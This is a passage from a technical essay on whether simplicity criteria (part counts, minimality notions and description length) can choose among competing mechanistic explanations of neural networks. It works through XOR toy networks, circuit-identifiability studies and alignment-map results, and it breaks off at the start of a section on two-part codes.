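# Simplicity as a Criterion for Choosing Among Explanations of a Neural Network

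## Why does one network admit several explanations, and where does simplicity come in?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look for a mechanistic explanation, an account of which algorithm a network runs and which of its parts carry out each step. They test an explanation mostly by overwriting something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. But several explanations that contradict one another can pass the same tests. Scientists in other fields often choose the simplest of several equally accurate theories, a habit called Occam's razor, and neural network researchers have borrowed it in several forms. Some count the parts or free parameters of an explanation. Others measure how many bits it takes to write the explanation down, or how widely a hypothesis spreads its probability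 over possible outcomes. Each rule ranks the explanations, but it is much less clear whether the top-ranked one is more likely to be a true description of the network.

### An XOR network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units in one direction. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a function to the sum. Here that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

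XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding the working parts of networks with provable guarantees, has a two-unit recipe for it:

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Of the two units, $h_1$ is on only for the input (1,0) and $h_2$ only for (0,1). Setting either to zero makes the sum wrong on one of the four inputs. Removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes is called ablation. In this network, ablation shows clearly that both units matter and what each one does.

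Disagreement over the explanation starts when the network has more units than it needs. XOR also means "at least one, but not both", and two further units can compute it that way. With $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the value of $h_3 - 2h_4$ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single network can contain all four units and output $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$, where any output above one half counts as a 1.

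| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Here, $h_1$ and $h_2$ get every input right when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are set to zero, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ get every input right when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are set to zero. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network, and if we compare only outputs, both circuits are perfectly faithful, as are four larger subsets of the sixteen possible. But the first circuit implies that the network detects a lone 1 in a particular place, while the second implies that it adds up the ones and cancels the case of two. When single units are removed, the network fails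 only without $h_4$, even though the first circuit doesn't contain $h_4$.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Take just $h_1$ and $h_2$. They are never on together for any of the four inputs, so the circuit's normal operation doesn't show whether the last step combines them by OR or by XOR. A researcher can also choose, for either unit, to let an activation of 0 stand for "true". Two codings for each unit and two candidates for the last gate make eight gate-by-gate interpretations. The codings only change what the activations are called, so only two interpretations really differ.

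An interchange intervention can separate the OR and XOR readings. It needs a proposed algorithm and an alignment map, the rule that says which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. Here the algorithm has a variable *a* ("first input on, second off"), which the map places at $h_1$, and a variable *b* (the reverse), which it places at $h_2$. If we run the circuit on (0,1) but set $h_1$ to the value it takes on (1,0), both units are on, the sum is 2, and the circuit's answer reads as 1. The answer should be 1 under OR and 0 under XOR, so this rules out the XOR reading. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. For the OR reading of the two-unit circuit, it is 100%.

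In the full four-unit network, the same algorithm with the same map does worse. If we run the network on (1,0) and copy in $h_1$ from (0,0), the algorithm predicts 0, but $h_3$ is still on and the network outputs 1. Across all sixteen pairs of inputs and both variables, the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction in 26 of 32 swaps, an IIA of 81%. The "at least one, but not both" algorithm, placed at $h_3$ and $h_4$, matches in 30 of 32, or 94%. The network runs both routes at once, so neither algorithm is a correct account of the whole network, though 94% would look like a success in a network that nobody had built by hand.

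### Counting the explanations of trained networks

Redundancy built in on purpose proves little about trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of trained networks are identifiable. The term comes from statistics and here means that exactly one explanation passes the stated tests. They trained feed-forward networks on logic gates, keeping them small enough to list and test every candidate explanation, and followed the two approaches that researchers commonly take.

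The "where-then-what" approach first searches for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, then identifies the logic gates each circuit's units could be computing. An interpretation counts as valid if the assignment of truth values to activations stays consistent through the circuit. One network trained on XOR had 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, with an average of 535.8 valid gate interpretations each. This gave about 45,500 circuit-and-interpretation pairs that the tests could not tell apart.

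The "what-then-where" route begins with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places where its variables might sit, using IIA as the test. For just two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings in that XOR network, all of them minimal, meaning that none used a part it didn't need. Mappings multiply, for example, when a layer that only copies $h_1$ and $h_2$ is added to the two-unit network above. The variable *a* can then sit at $h_1$ or its copy, and *b* at $h_2$ or its copy, which gives four perfect mappings for one algorithm.

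A second XOR network in the same paper had fewer perfect circuits, 59, but 114,230 interpretations of them. Of 56 candidate formulas for XOR, four aligned with the network. The alignment test ruled out the other 52, so these tests exclude many explanations but do not narrow them to one.

The raw counts can also include explanations that differ only in naming. In the hand-built circuit, six of the eight interpretations were renamings of the other two, and an average of 535.8 interpretations does not by itself show how many differ in substance. The four surviving formulas and the two algorithms with perfect mappings are stronger evidence of competing explanations, because these explanations differ over which algorithm the network runs.

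When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. Training one network on several gates at once reduced these numbers. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, also found many more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. Task complexity strongly predicted the number of circuits, while sparsity was only weakly linked to uniqueness. These results suggest that a network with more to do has less spare capacity. But multiple explanations remained, and Méloux and colleagues report that longer training and added noise did not remove them either.

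Enumeration quickly becomes impractical because each connection is either in a circuit or out of it, so a network with *n* connections has $2^n$ candidate circuits. That is 4,096 for the twelve connections of the four-unit network, and every twenty further connections multiply the number by about a million. Even at their scale, Méloux and colleagues limited the search to circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, which excludes those that retain most of the network. Their counts are therefore lower bounds. They also tried a task beyond logic gates, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 circuits. These toy results can't settle how many ties to expect in a language model, which is far wider than these networks and trained on far more tasks at once. The extra width should produce more ties, by the trend above, but the extra tasks should produce fewer.

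Some evidence from language models suggests that explanations often tie. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave models of roughly one billion parameters two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero Simba to the answer "Scar". He selected 12 neurons per riddle and overwrote them with the values they take when the question asks only for the main character, which usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough. In 3 of 10 riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third, two subsets with no shared neurons could each tip the model's preference. Such alternatives were rarer where the model was more confident of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "confident" after seeing some of the results and calls the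 finding exploratory.

His other experiment shows that a circuit can pass under one kind of ablation and fail under another, even in the same network. Twelve neurons in a smaller model seemed to matter for questions about capital cities, because setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%. Overwriting them with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations barely changed from question to question, so zeroing removed a near-constant signal that the answer relied on, while overwriting left it in place.

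Different circuits can still implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a standard discovery algorithm to extract 75 circuits from five language models, all for the same sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked specialised. For example, those for rare words were larger. But connections found with one class of words also worked for the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of connections common to most classes recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and their method detected the difference, so the result in the language models is not simply due to an insensitive method. This suggests that the discovery algorithm returns one of a family of interchangeable circuits. If so, describing networks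 more coarsely would remove some of the competing explanations, but not the rival algorithms in the XOR networks.

### Ties with nothing hidden

In most sciences, rival theories of equal standing survive because evidence is missing. Astronomers, for example, cannot move a star to see what happens. With a neural network, the researcher knows every weight, can run the network on any input, and can overwrite any combination of activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, rightly counts this as an advantage over other sciences. Looking inside a network can distinguish between explanations that its behaviour cannot. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same law when the experimenter sets the input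 and reads the output after a fixed delay. No number of such trials can distinguish the two networks, but recording from one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network in about 17 trials.

Several explanations can tie even when researchers can see inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task as a set of questions about the network ("what would the output be if this unit were 1?"), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, apart from symmetries that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Ties can arise because the class is so loose that many explanations fit, in which case the remedy is a narrower class. They can also arise from overdetermination, where the network has several routes to an output and each would be enough alone.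 In that case, asking more questions is the better remedy.

The paper's own example is even smaller than the XOR network. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". If the only test is whether a circuit reproduces the output with everything else set to zero, then A alone, B alone and the pair all pass. Preferring the smallest leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them, because swapping them changes nothing in the network. Further tests can check what happens when A or B is set by hand. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Of the candidates, only the pair passes every test. Here the extra tests select the largest explanation, and a researcher who settled for the smallest would be wrong about half the mechanism. The four-unit XOR network behaves in the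 same way.

New questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything exactly, but they can never eliminate the network itself, written out weight by weight. That explanation is complete and correct, but it adds nothing to what researchers already have. Anyone who wants a shorter one has to bring in a preference for shortness. Complete access to the network puts the field in a favourable position, but it does not supply that preference.

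### Three uses of simplicity

That preference does different jobs, which discussions of Occam's razor often run together.

The most modest use of simplicity is to break ties. When two explanations fit equally well, the researcher takes the one with fewer parts. In the four-unit network, this rules out the circuit made of $h_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$, which has one unit more than necessary. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ still ties with the pair $h_3$ and $h_4$ at two units each, unless one also counts the constant −1 inside $h_4$, which makes the first pair simpler by one number. It is hard to believe that the −1 has anything to do with which pair matters more in the network. This kind of counting often fails to break ties in trained networks too.

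A researcher may also trade accuracy for brevity. The "at least one, but not both" algorithm predicts 30 of 32 swaps with two units, and the network's own formula predicts all 32 with four. Whether using two fewer units justifies two wrong predictions depends on how the researcher weighs size against accuracy. Researchers often do this by choosing a threshold. He and colleagues define the size of a circuit as the smallest number of components whose interchange interventions succeed more often than a chosen rate. By one such measurement, five language models of the same design that differ only in their random starting point each needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) for a grammatical task. With a threshold of 95%, some needed two and some three. Measuring both the explanation and its errors in bits, as description length does, is an attempt to weigh them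 less arbitrarily.

The remaining use of simplicity is an assumption researchers make before comparing any explanations, that a short one exists. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the field's aim as discovering a "succinct" algorithmic process behind a model's decisions, and adds that no precise notion of a valid interpretation exists. The other two uses are rules for choosing among candidate explanations, whereas this one is a factual assumption about trained networks that may be false for a given network and task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* documents that circuit discovery and several other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a search confined to short explanations may return one even when the assumption is false. Finding a short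 explanation that passes is therefore weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems.

Simplicity may be justified in one use and not in another. Networks might run compact algorithms while the tie-breaking rules in current use pick the wrong ones. Or a short account with a few errors might be excellent for predicting a network whose actual workings are sprawling. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a person who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but that the lack of one becomes a problem for a person who wants to understand it. Short explanations are also convenient, since people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and people would prefer them whatever networks were like inside. That preference leaves open whether the simpler of two accounts with the same test results is also more likely to be true.

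## Does counting parts or free parameters single out one explanation?

The most direct way to choose the simpler of two explanations is to count what each contains and pick the one with the smaller count. Most work on circuits does this in some form, because researchers generally find smaller circuits easier to interpret. But counting rarely singles out one explanation, and when it does, that explanation can be wrong about how the network works. Counting parts also leaves out the alignment map, which can contain far more than the algorithm it goes with.

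### What there is to count

Current language models are transformers, which consist of attention heads and of blocks called MLPs (small feed-forward networks). Researchers draw a transformer as a graph in which these components are the nodes, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 156 components and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers still use heavily. A circuit made of a thousand edges drawn at random, about 3% of the total, already touches all 156 components, so it is small if we count edges but is the whole network if we count nodes.

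Circuits can also rank differently by the share of a model's edges they keep than by the number of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept 9.1% of the edges in a model with a billion parameters and 4.4% in one with 410 million. But the bigger model has fewer layers and heads, and so fewer edges in total. Its circuits had about 900 edges, while the smaller model's had about 3,500.

The count also depends on the error tolerance. The algorithm they used goes through the edges and removes each one whose removal shifts the model's output by less than a threshold. Moving one step up or down their list of eleven thresholds changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps only the circuit's edges or also every other edge that leaves one of its components. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points,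 so a researcher can easily report the edge count of one circuit next to the accuracy of a much larger one.

Some researchers count features rather than components. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and L0 is the average number of entries active on one input. A low L0 means a short list of features for each input, but L0 does not measure the size of the dictionary. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits built from such features are any more unique than circuits built from heads and edges.

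### Four meanings of "minimal"

Suppose we have settled on the unit. Minimality, the lack of any part to spare, can still mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four, and illustrates them with a toy network of six components whose outputs are combined by XOR:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$. A subset of the components is faithful here if its output matches the network's on all four inputs.

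| Notion | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Some part exists whose removal breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinality-minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal example shows why the third notion is needed. Removing only $v_2$ or only $v_3$ makes the circuit fail, but removing both does not, because $v_1$ still performs the task.

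Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 are faithful, and five of those are subset-minimal: $v_1$ alone, and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Only $v_1$ meets the strongest notion of minimality, so counting does single out one circuit here. But we learn only a limited amount from this, because removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network makes the output wrong. The smallest circuit therefore leaves out four components that the full network needs.

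Circuits that are minimal in a weaker sense are easier to find. Suppose we remove a network's components one at a time in some fixed order. The full network passes the test and the empty one fails, so at some point removing one more component makes the circuit fail. A binary search finds such a point in a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The result is a quasi-minimal circuit, which may still contain many unnecessary components. A greedy search goes through the components once and removes each one that the circuit can spare, reaching a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating these sweeps until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the network's size. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the binary search takes about 15 tests, the single sweep takes 32,491, and the repeated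 sweeps can take on the order of a billion. None of the three is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

The single pass is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit which passes still passes when parts are added to it. (The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, since $v_1$ passes alone but fails together with $v_2$.) The greedy search keeps a part only when the circuit fails without it. Any proper subset of the final circuit lacks at least one of the kept parts, so it is contained in a circuit that failed, and under a monotonic test it must fail too.

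*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how to build a monotonic test. Tests usually overwrite the excluded parts with one fixed value, such as zero. The paper instead requires the circuit to match the network's output for every combination of values that the excluded parts could take over a region of inputs. Adding a part back only fixes it at a value the test already covered, so a circuit that passes will still pass.

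Such guarantees are slow to compute. On a small MNIST network, certifying that a circuit matches the network's output throughout a region of inputs, which is only half of that requirement, took about ten minutes per circuit, while checking sampled inputs took a third of a second. The weaker sampling test produced smaller circuits, with 12.6 neurons on average against 15.8 for the certified ones, but only 19% of these smaller circuits matched the network throughout the region.

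### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

The strongest notion, the circuit with the fewest parts, is what most people mean by the simplest circuit, and it is hard to find. For example, let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, and let four hidden units, numbered 1 to 4, each copy it. Three units in the next layer compute "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", and the output is 1 if all three are on, so the network outputs $x$. When ablation sets units to zero, a choice of copying units is faithful if it includes at least one from each pair, so unit 1 is enough by itself. But a greedy search that tries removing unit 1 first will drop it, since the other three are enough without it, and must then keep units 2, 3 and 4. That circuit is subset-minimal but has three times as many copying units as necessary.

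We can replace the three pairs with any list of groups of any size. Finding the smallest circuit then means finding the fewest units that include at least one member of every group. This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. No known method avoids exponentially long running times in the worst case, and most experts believe none exists. A fast, general method for finding smallest circuits would also solve the hitting set problem quickly.

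Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), who introduced quasi-minimality, formalised circuit search problems for feed-forward networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Many of these problems are intractable, and many stay intractable even when particular features of the network or the circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is acceptable. These are worst-case results, and the problems may be easier for trained networks.

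*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* takes advantage of that possibility. Its slowest algorithm looks for blocking sets, which are small groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the size of the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets found so far is therefore a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. With enough blocking sets, the bound becomes exact. In experiments on small image classifiers, with blocking sets of at most three parts, some of the greedy circuits met the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed the test. For a language model with tens of thousands of edges, a claim to have found the smallest circuit will almost always lack such a proof. The researcher has only the smallest circuit that one search procedure found, and the result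 may depend on the order in which the procedure tried the parts.

### Two copies of one unit

Preferring a smallest circuit would be a problem even if finding one took no computation. In the earlier network, two hidden units, A and B, copy the input $x$, and either is enough to turn the output on. A alone and B alone are both smallest circuits, and we can see the problem with preferring either by writing out what each explanation predicts under intervention.

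| Intervention | Network's output | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either suffices" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| A set to 0 | $x$ | **0** | $x$ | $x$ |
| B set to 0 | $x$ | $x$ | **0** | $x$ |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | **$x$** | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | **$x$** | 1 | 1 |

The entries in bold are wrong for one of the two inputs. Someone who believes "A does it" expects the network to break when A is ablated, but it still works. The account that is right in every row is the longest. It has to name both units and say that they are joined by "or", because a list of A and B alone would also fit a network that needs both.

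A rule that trades errors against size recovers the true account only for some penalties and some sets of tests. Suppose we weight the six rows equally, treat both inputs as equally likely, add a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit and pick the explanation with the lowest score. A one-unit explanation scores $1/6 + \lambda$ and the true account, which has two units, scores $2\lambda$, so the true account wins only if $\lambda$ is below one sixth. If we test only the first row, all three explanations make no errors and the true account loses for any positive penalty. On that row it fails even the weakest of the four notions of minimality, because removing either unit alone doesn't break the circuit.

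*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a general version of the tie between A and B. Let $\sigma$ be the operation that exchanges A and B. It leaves the network exactly as it was, so an explanation $e$ and its mirror image $\sigma(e)$ make the same errors, provided the tests treat A and B alike. If the penalty treats them alike too, then

$$L(\sigma(e)) + P(\sigma(e)) = L(e) + P(e)$$

where $L$ is the error on the tests and $P$ is the penalty for complexity. An explanation that differs from its mirror image can therefore never win alone. This holds for counts of nodes or edges, and for any other preference that respects the symmetry, however sophisticated. Only an explanation that $\sigma$ leaves unchanged, such as "either suffices", can be the unique winner, and it is not one of the smallest.

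A researcher can break the tie by convention, for instance by keeping the unit with the lower number. The greedy search breaks it by default, because it drops whichever copy it tries first. Trained networks seldom contain exact duplicates, so the argument rarely applies to them exactly. A sufficiently fine rule will choose between near-duplicates, but the choice will depend on slight differences left by training, which reveal little about how the network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of tied explanations in such cases.

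Explanations of a trained network can tie on the number of parts or free parameters. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and wrote that, in these networks, "simplicity or sparsity cannot single out one explanation". Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping that passed every swap, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that a difference in count should decide between explanations, and ask whether a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

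### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found duplication among the parts of a well-known circuit in a language model, and they designed their tests around it. The circuit lets GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, which is the name that occurs only once. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as part of the circuit and sorted them into seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

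When the team ablated the name movers, the model still gave the right answer. Other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying, and the team named them backup name mover heads. A test run only on the intact model gives no reason to include these heads in the circuit. But they are plainly part of how GPT-2 small would answer if something disrupted the main heads, and the team included them.

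Two of the team's tests bear on this. Let $F$ be the average margin by which a model or circuit prefers the right name to the wrong one, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. Completeness requires that for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In other words, circuit and model should respond alike when the same heads are ablated in both. Minimality requires that for every head $v$ in the circuit there is some subset $K$ of the other heads for which

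$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, so that every head matters in at least one situation.

In the two-unit network, the circuit consisting of A alone is not complete, because if we ablate A in both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 and the network still outputs $x$. The circuit with both units is complete, and it also passes the minimality test, because A determines the output once B has been ablated. So this minimality test accepts the true account, which all four notions in the earlier table reject when only outputs are tested. But it requires many more tests, since a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could only sample some of these and search greedily for ones whose ablation made the circuit and model behave differently. The circuit reproduced 87% of the model's margin on ordinary sentences, but the greedy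 search did find such subsets, and the team acknowledged that gaps remained.

Backup behaviour is not limited to one task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes other cases in which attention heads increase their contribution after an important head is ablated. Wherever this happens, the smallest circuit that reproduces the intact model's behaviour will tend to leave out the backup heads.

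### Whether different circuits share one mechanism

Ties between circuits would matter much less if the tied circuits were the same mechanism in different forms, and two papers from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their copying circuits looked different but worked alike. In the largest model, two circuits extracted with different samples of words from the same frequency range had only 38.5% of their combined edges in common, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different ranges. Edges found for only one range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range, depending on the model. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement had similar results.

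The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges, which probably explains the gap. A researcher who preferred smaller circuits would have picked the ones that transferred less well.

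Mahale returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task and tried every combination of seven analysis choices, including the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the measure of faithfulness and the threshold. He took all the options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. He also compared which examples each circuit got right using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.015, so by this measure the circuits were not interchangeable. Mahale offers the result as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

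The low overlap partly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% of its combined edges with a 10,000-edge one, even if it lies entirely inside it. Nearly a fifth of all pairs differed in size this much. The low kappa is harder to explain this way, because it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. But kappa discounts the agreement that comes from both circuits being mostly right. The largest circuits got about 95% of examples right and agreed on 92% of them, but failed on different ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether one circuit does another's job, and occasional mismatched failures matter little to that question.

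As far as I can see from the designs, the two results are compatible if one method with fixed settings returns interchangeable versions of a mechanism and different methods return different things. This is a guess, because the papers also differ in task and model, and Mahale had not yet run his planned repeat on a second model when he published.

Mahale's results on GPT-2 small show that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't tell us which explanation to believe. He mechanically translated each circuit into a short statement of the sort a company might file with a regulator, saying whether the behaviour sits in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. The statements differed in 73% of all pairs of circuits, and the two most common placed the behaviour in early layers and in late layers. Among the 2,492 combinations that produced a 10-edge circuit, the smallest size,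 the statements still differed in 45% of pairs. These circuits also performed worst, getting about half of the examples right. Holding size fixed does remove much of the disagreement, lowering the rate to 27% overall. At equal size, the discovered circuits also agreed with one another more than random ones did, so circuit discovery does find something in the model.

### The parameters hidden in the alignment map

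The explanations so far have been lists of parts. An explanation that starts from an algorithm also includes an alignment map, which people usually leave out when they call the algorithm simple. In the XOR networks the map was trivial because variable *a* sat at unit $h_1$. Larger networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers fit the map by training it. A common method, distributed alignment search, looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that gives each variable its own set of coordinates. For a layer 768 numbers wide, as in GPT-2 small, a rotation has $768 \times 767 / 2 = 294{,}528$ free parameters, while the algorithm being tested may have only two variables.

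Rotations are linear, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable and that the network agrees with the algorithm on unmodified inputs. Each layer must also give different activations to different inputs, so that no information about the input is lost, and must have spare activations that lead to each possible output. Finally, each layer needs enough dimensions to give each variable its own share.

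The four-unit XOR network is small enough to see why this works. Its activations are different for each of the four inputs, as the theorem requires. The two-unit version doesn't meet this requirement because (0,0) and (1,1) both switch off both units. One algorithm computes the variables *a*, "first input on, second off", and *b*, the reverse, and outputs "*a* or *b*". The simple map that placed them at $h_1$ and $h_2$ gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 81%. Suppose instead that the map can be any lookup table, with a tag to tell apart inputs that share the same *a* and *b*.

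| *a* | *b* | Tag | Activations $(h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4)$ | Arises on input | Output read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0) | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (0,0,2,1) | (1,1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1,0,1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0,1,1,0) | (0,1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (3,0,0,0) | none | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | (4,0,0,0) | none | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | (5,0,0,0) | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (6,0,0,0) | none | 1 |

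To swap a variable, we look up the row for the current activations, change the variable, and write the activations from the new row into the network. One of the swaps that failed earlier ran the network on (1,0) and copied in *a* from (0,0). For this swap, we now move from the third row of the table to the first, and the network outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm also predicts the other 31 swaps correctly. The last four rows contain activations that the network never produces on its own, chosen only because they lead to the output the algorithm predicts. A similar table raises the score of the rival algorithm, "at least one, but not both", from 94% to 100%. When we can choose the map freely, the swaps no longer give the two algorithms different scores.

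In this table, the map itself identifies the input from the activations, runs the algorithm on it, and sets the network to a state with the right answer. The proof of the general theorem also relies on the map being free to read anything from a layer and write anything back.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice by training flexible non-linear maps. On the indirect-object task, the maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already agrees with the algorithm. It is possible because a swap combines two different inputs, and a powerful map can send the combination to a state that neither input produces but that happens to give the desired answer.

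The XOR explanation no longer looks simple once we count the contents of its table. The algorithm is two variables and an "or", but the table that maps it to the network has eight rows of four activations, or 32 numbers, while the network has twelve connections and one constant. The table also grows with the number of inputs. An XOR-like task on 20 binary inputs has over a million input combinations, and each needs at least one row. A short algorithm and its map can therefore be longer together than the weights they were supposed to summarise. This is a reason to count the map as well as the algorithm, as description length tries to do.

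The usual remedy is to restrict the map to linear functions, which is in effect a simplicity rule. It relies on the hypothesis that networks store their variables as directions in activation space. If a network stores a variable in some curved way, a linear map will miss it, and the researcher will reject an algorithm that the network does run. If we relax the restriction, more and more algorithms pass, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled place to stop in between. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because changing the activations along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't use in normal operation, and still produce the expected change in output.

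To measure how much of a flexible method's success comes from its flexibility, researchers can apply it to the same architecture with random weights and subtract that score from the trained model's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. Its probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, far better than chance, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues already score 100% on random models, so a trained model cannot score higher.

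## How is the description length of an explanation measured?

An explanation that consists of an algorithm, an alignment map and a list of exceptions is hard to measure by counting, because its parts have no common unit. Description length measures all three in bits. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit something under a code agreed on beforehand with the receiver. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which is to prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message for the hypothesis and the data together. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), an overview of the theory that grew out of this proposal, equates the best explanation of some data with the shortest description of them.

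### A message in two parts

The simplest version is the two-part code. The sender first states a hypothesis $H$, then whatever $H$ gets wrong or leaves open about the data $D$, and the total length is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

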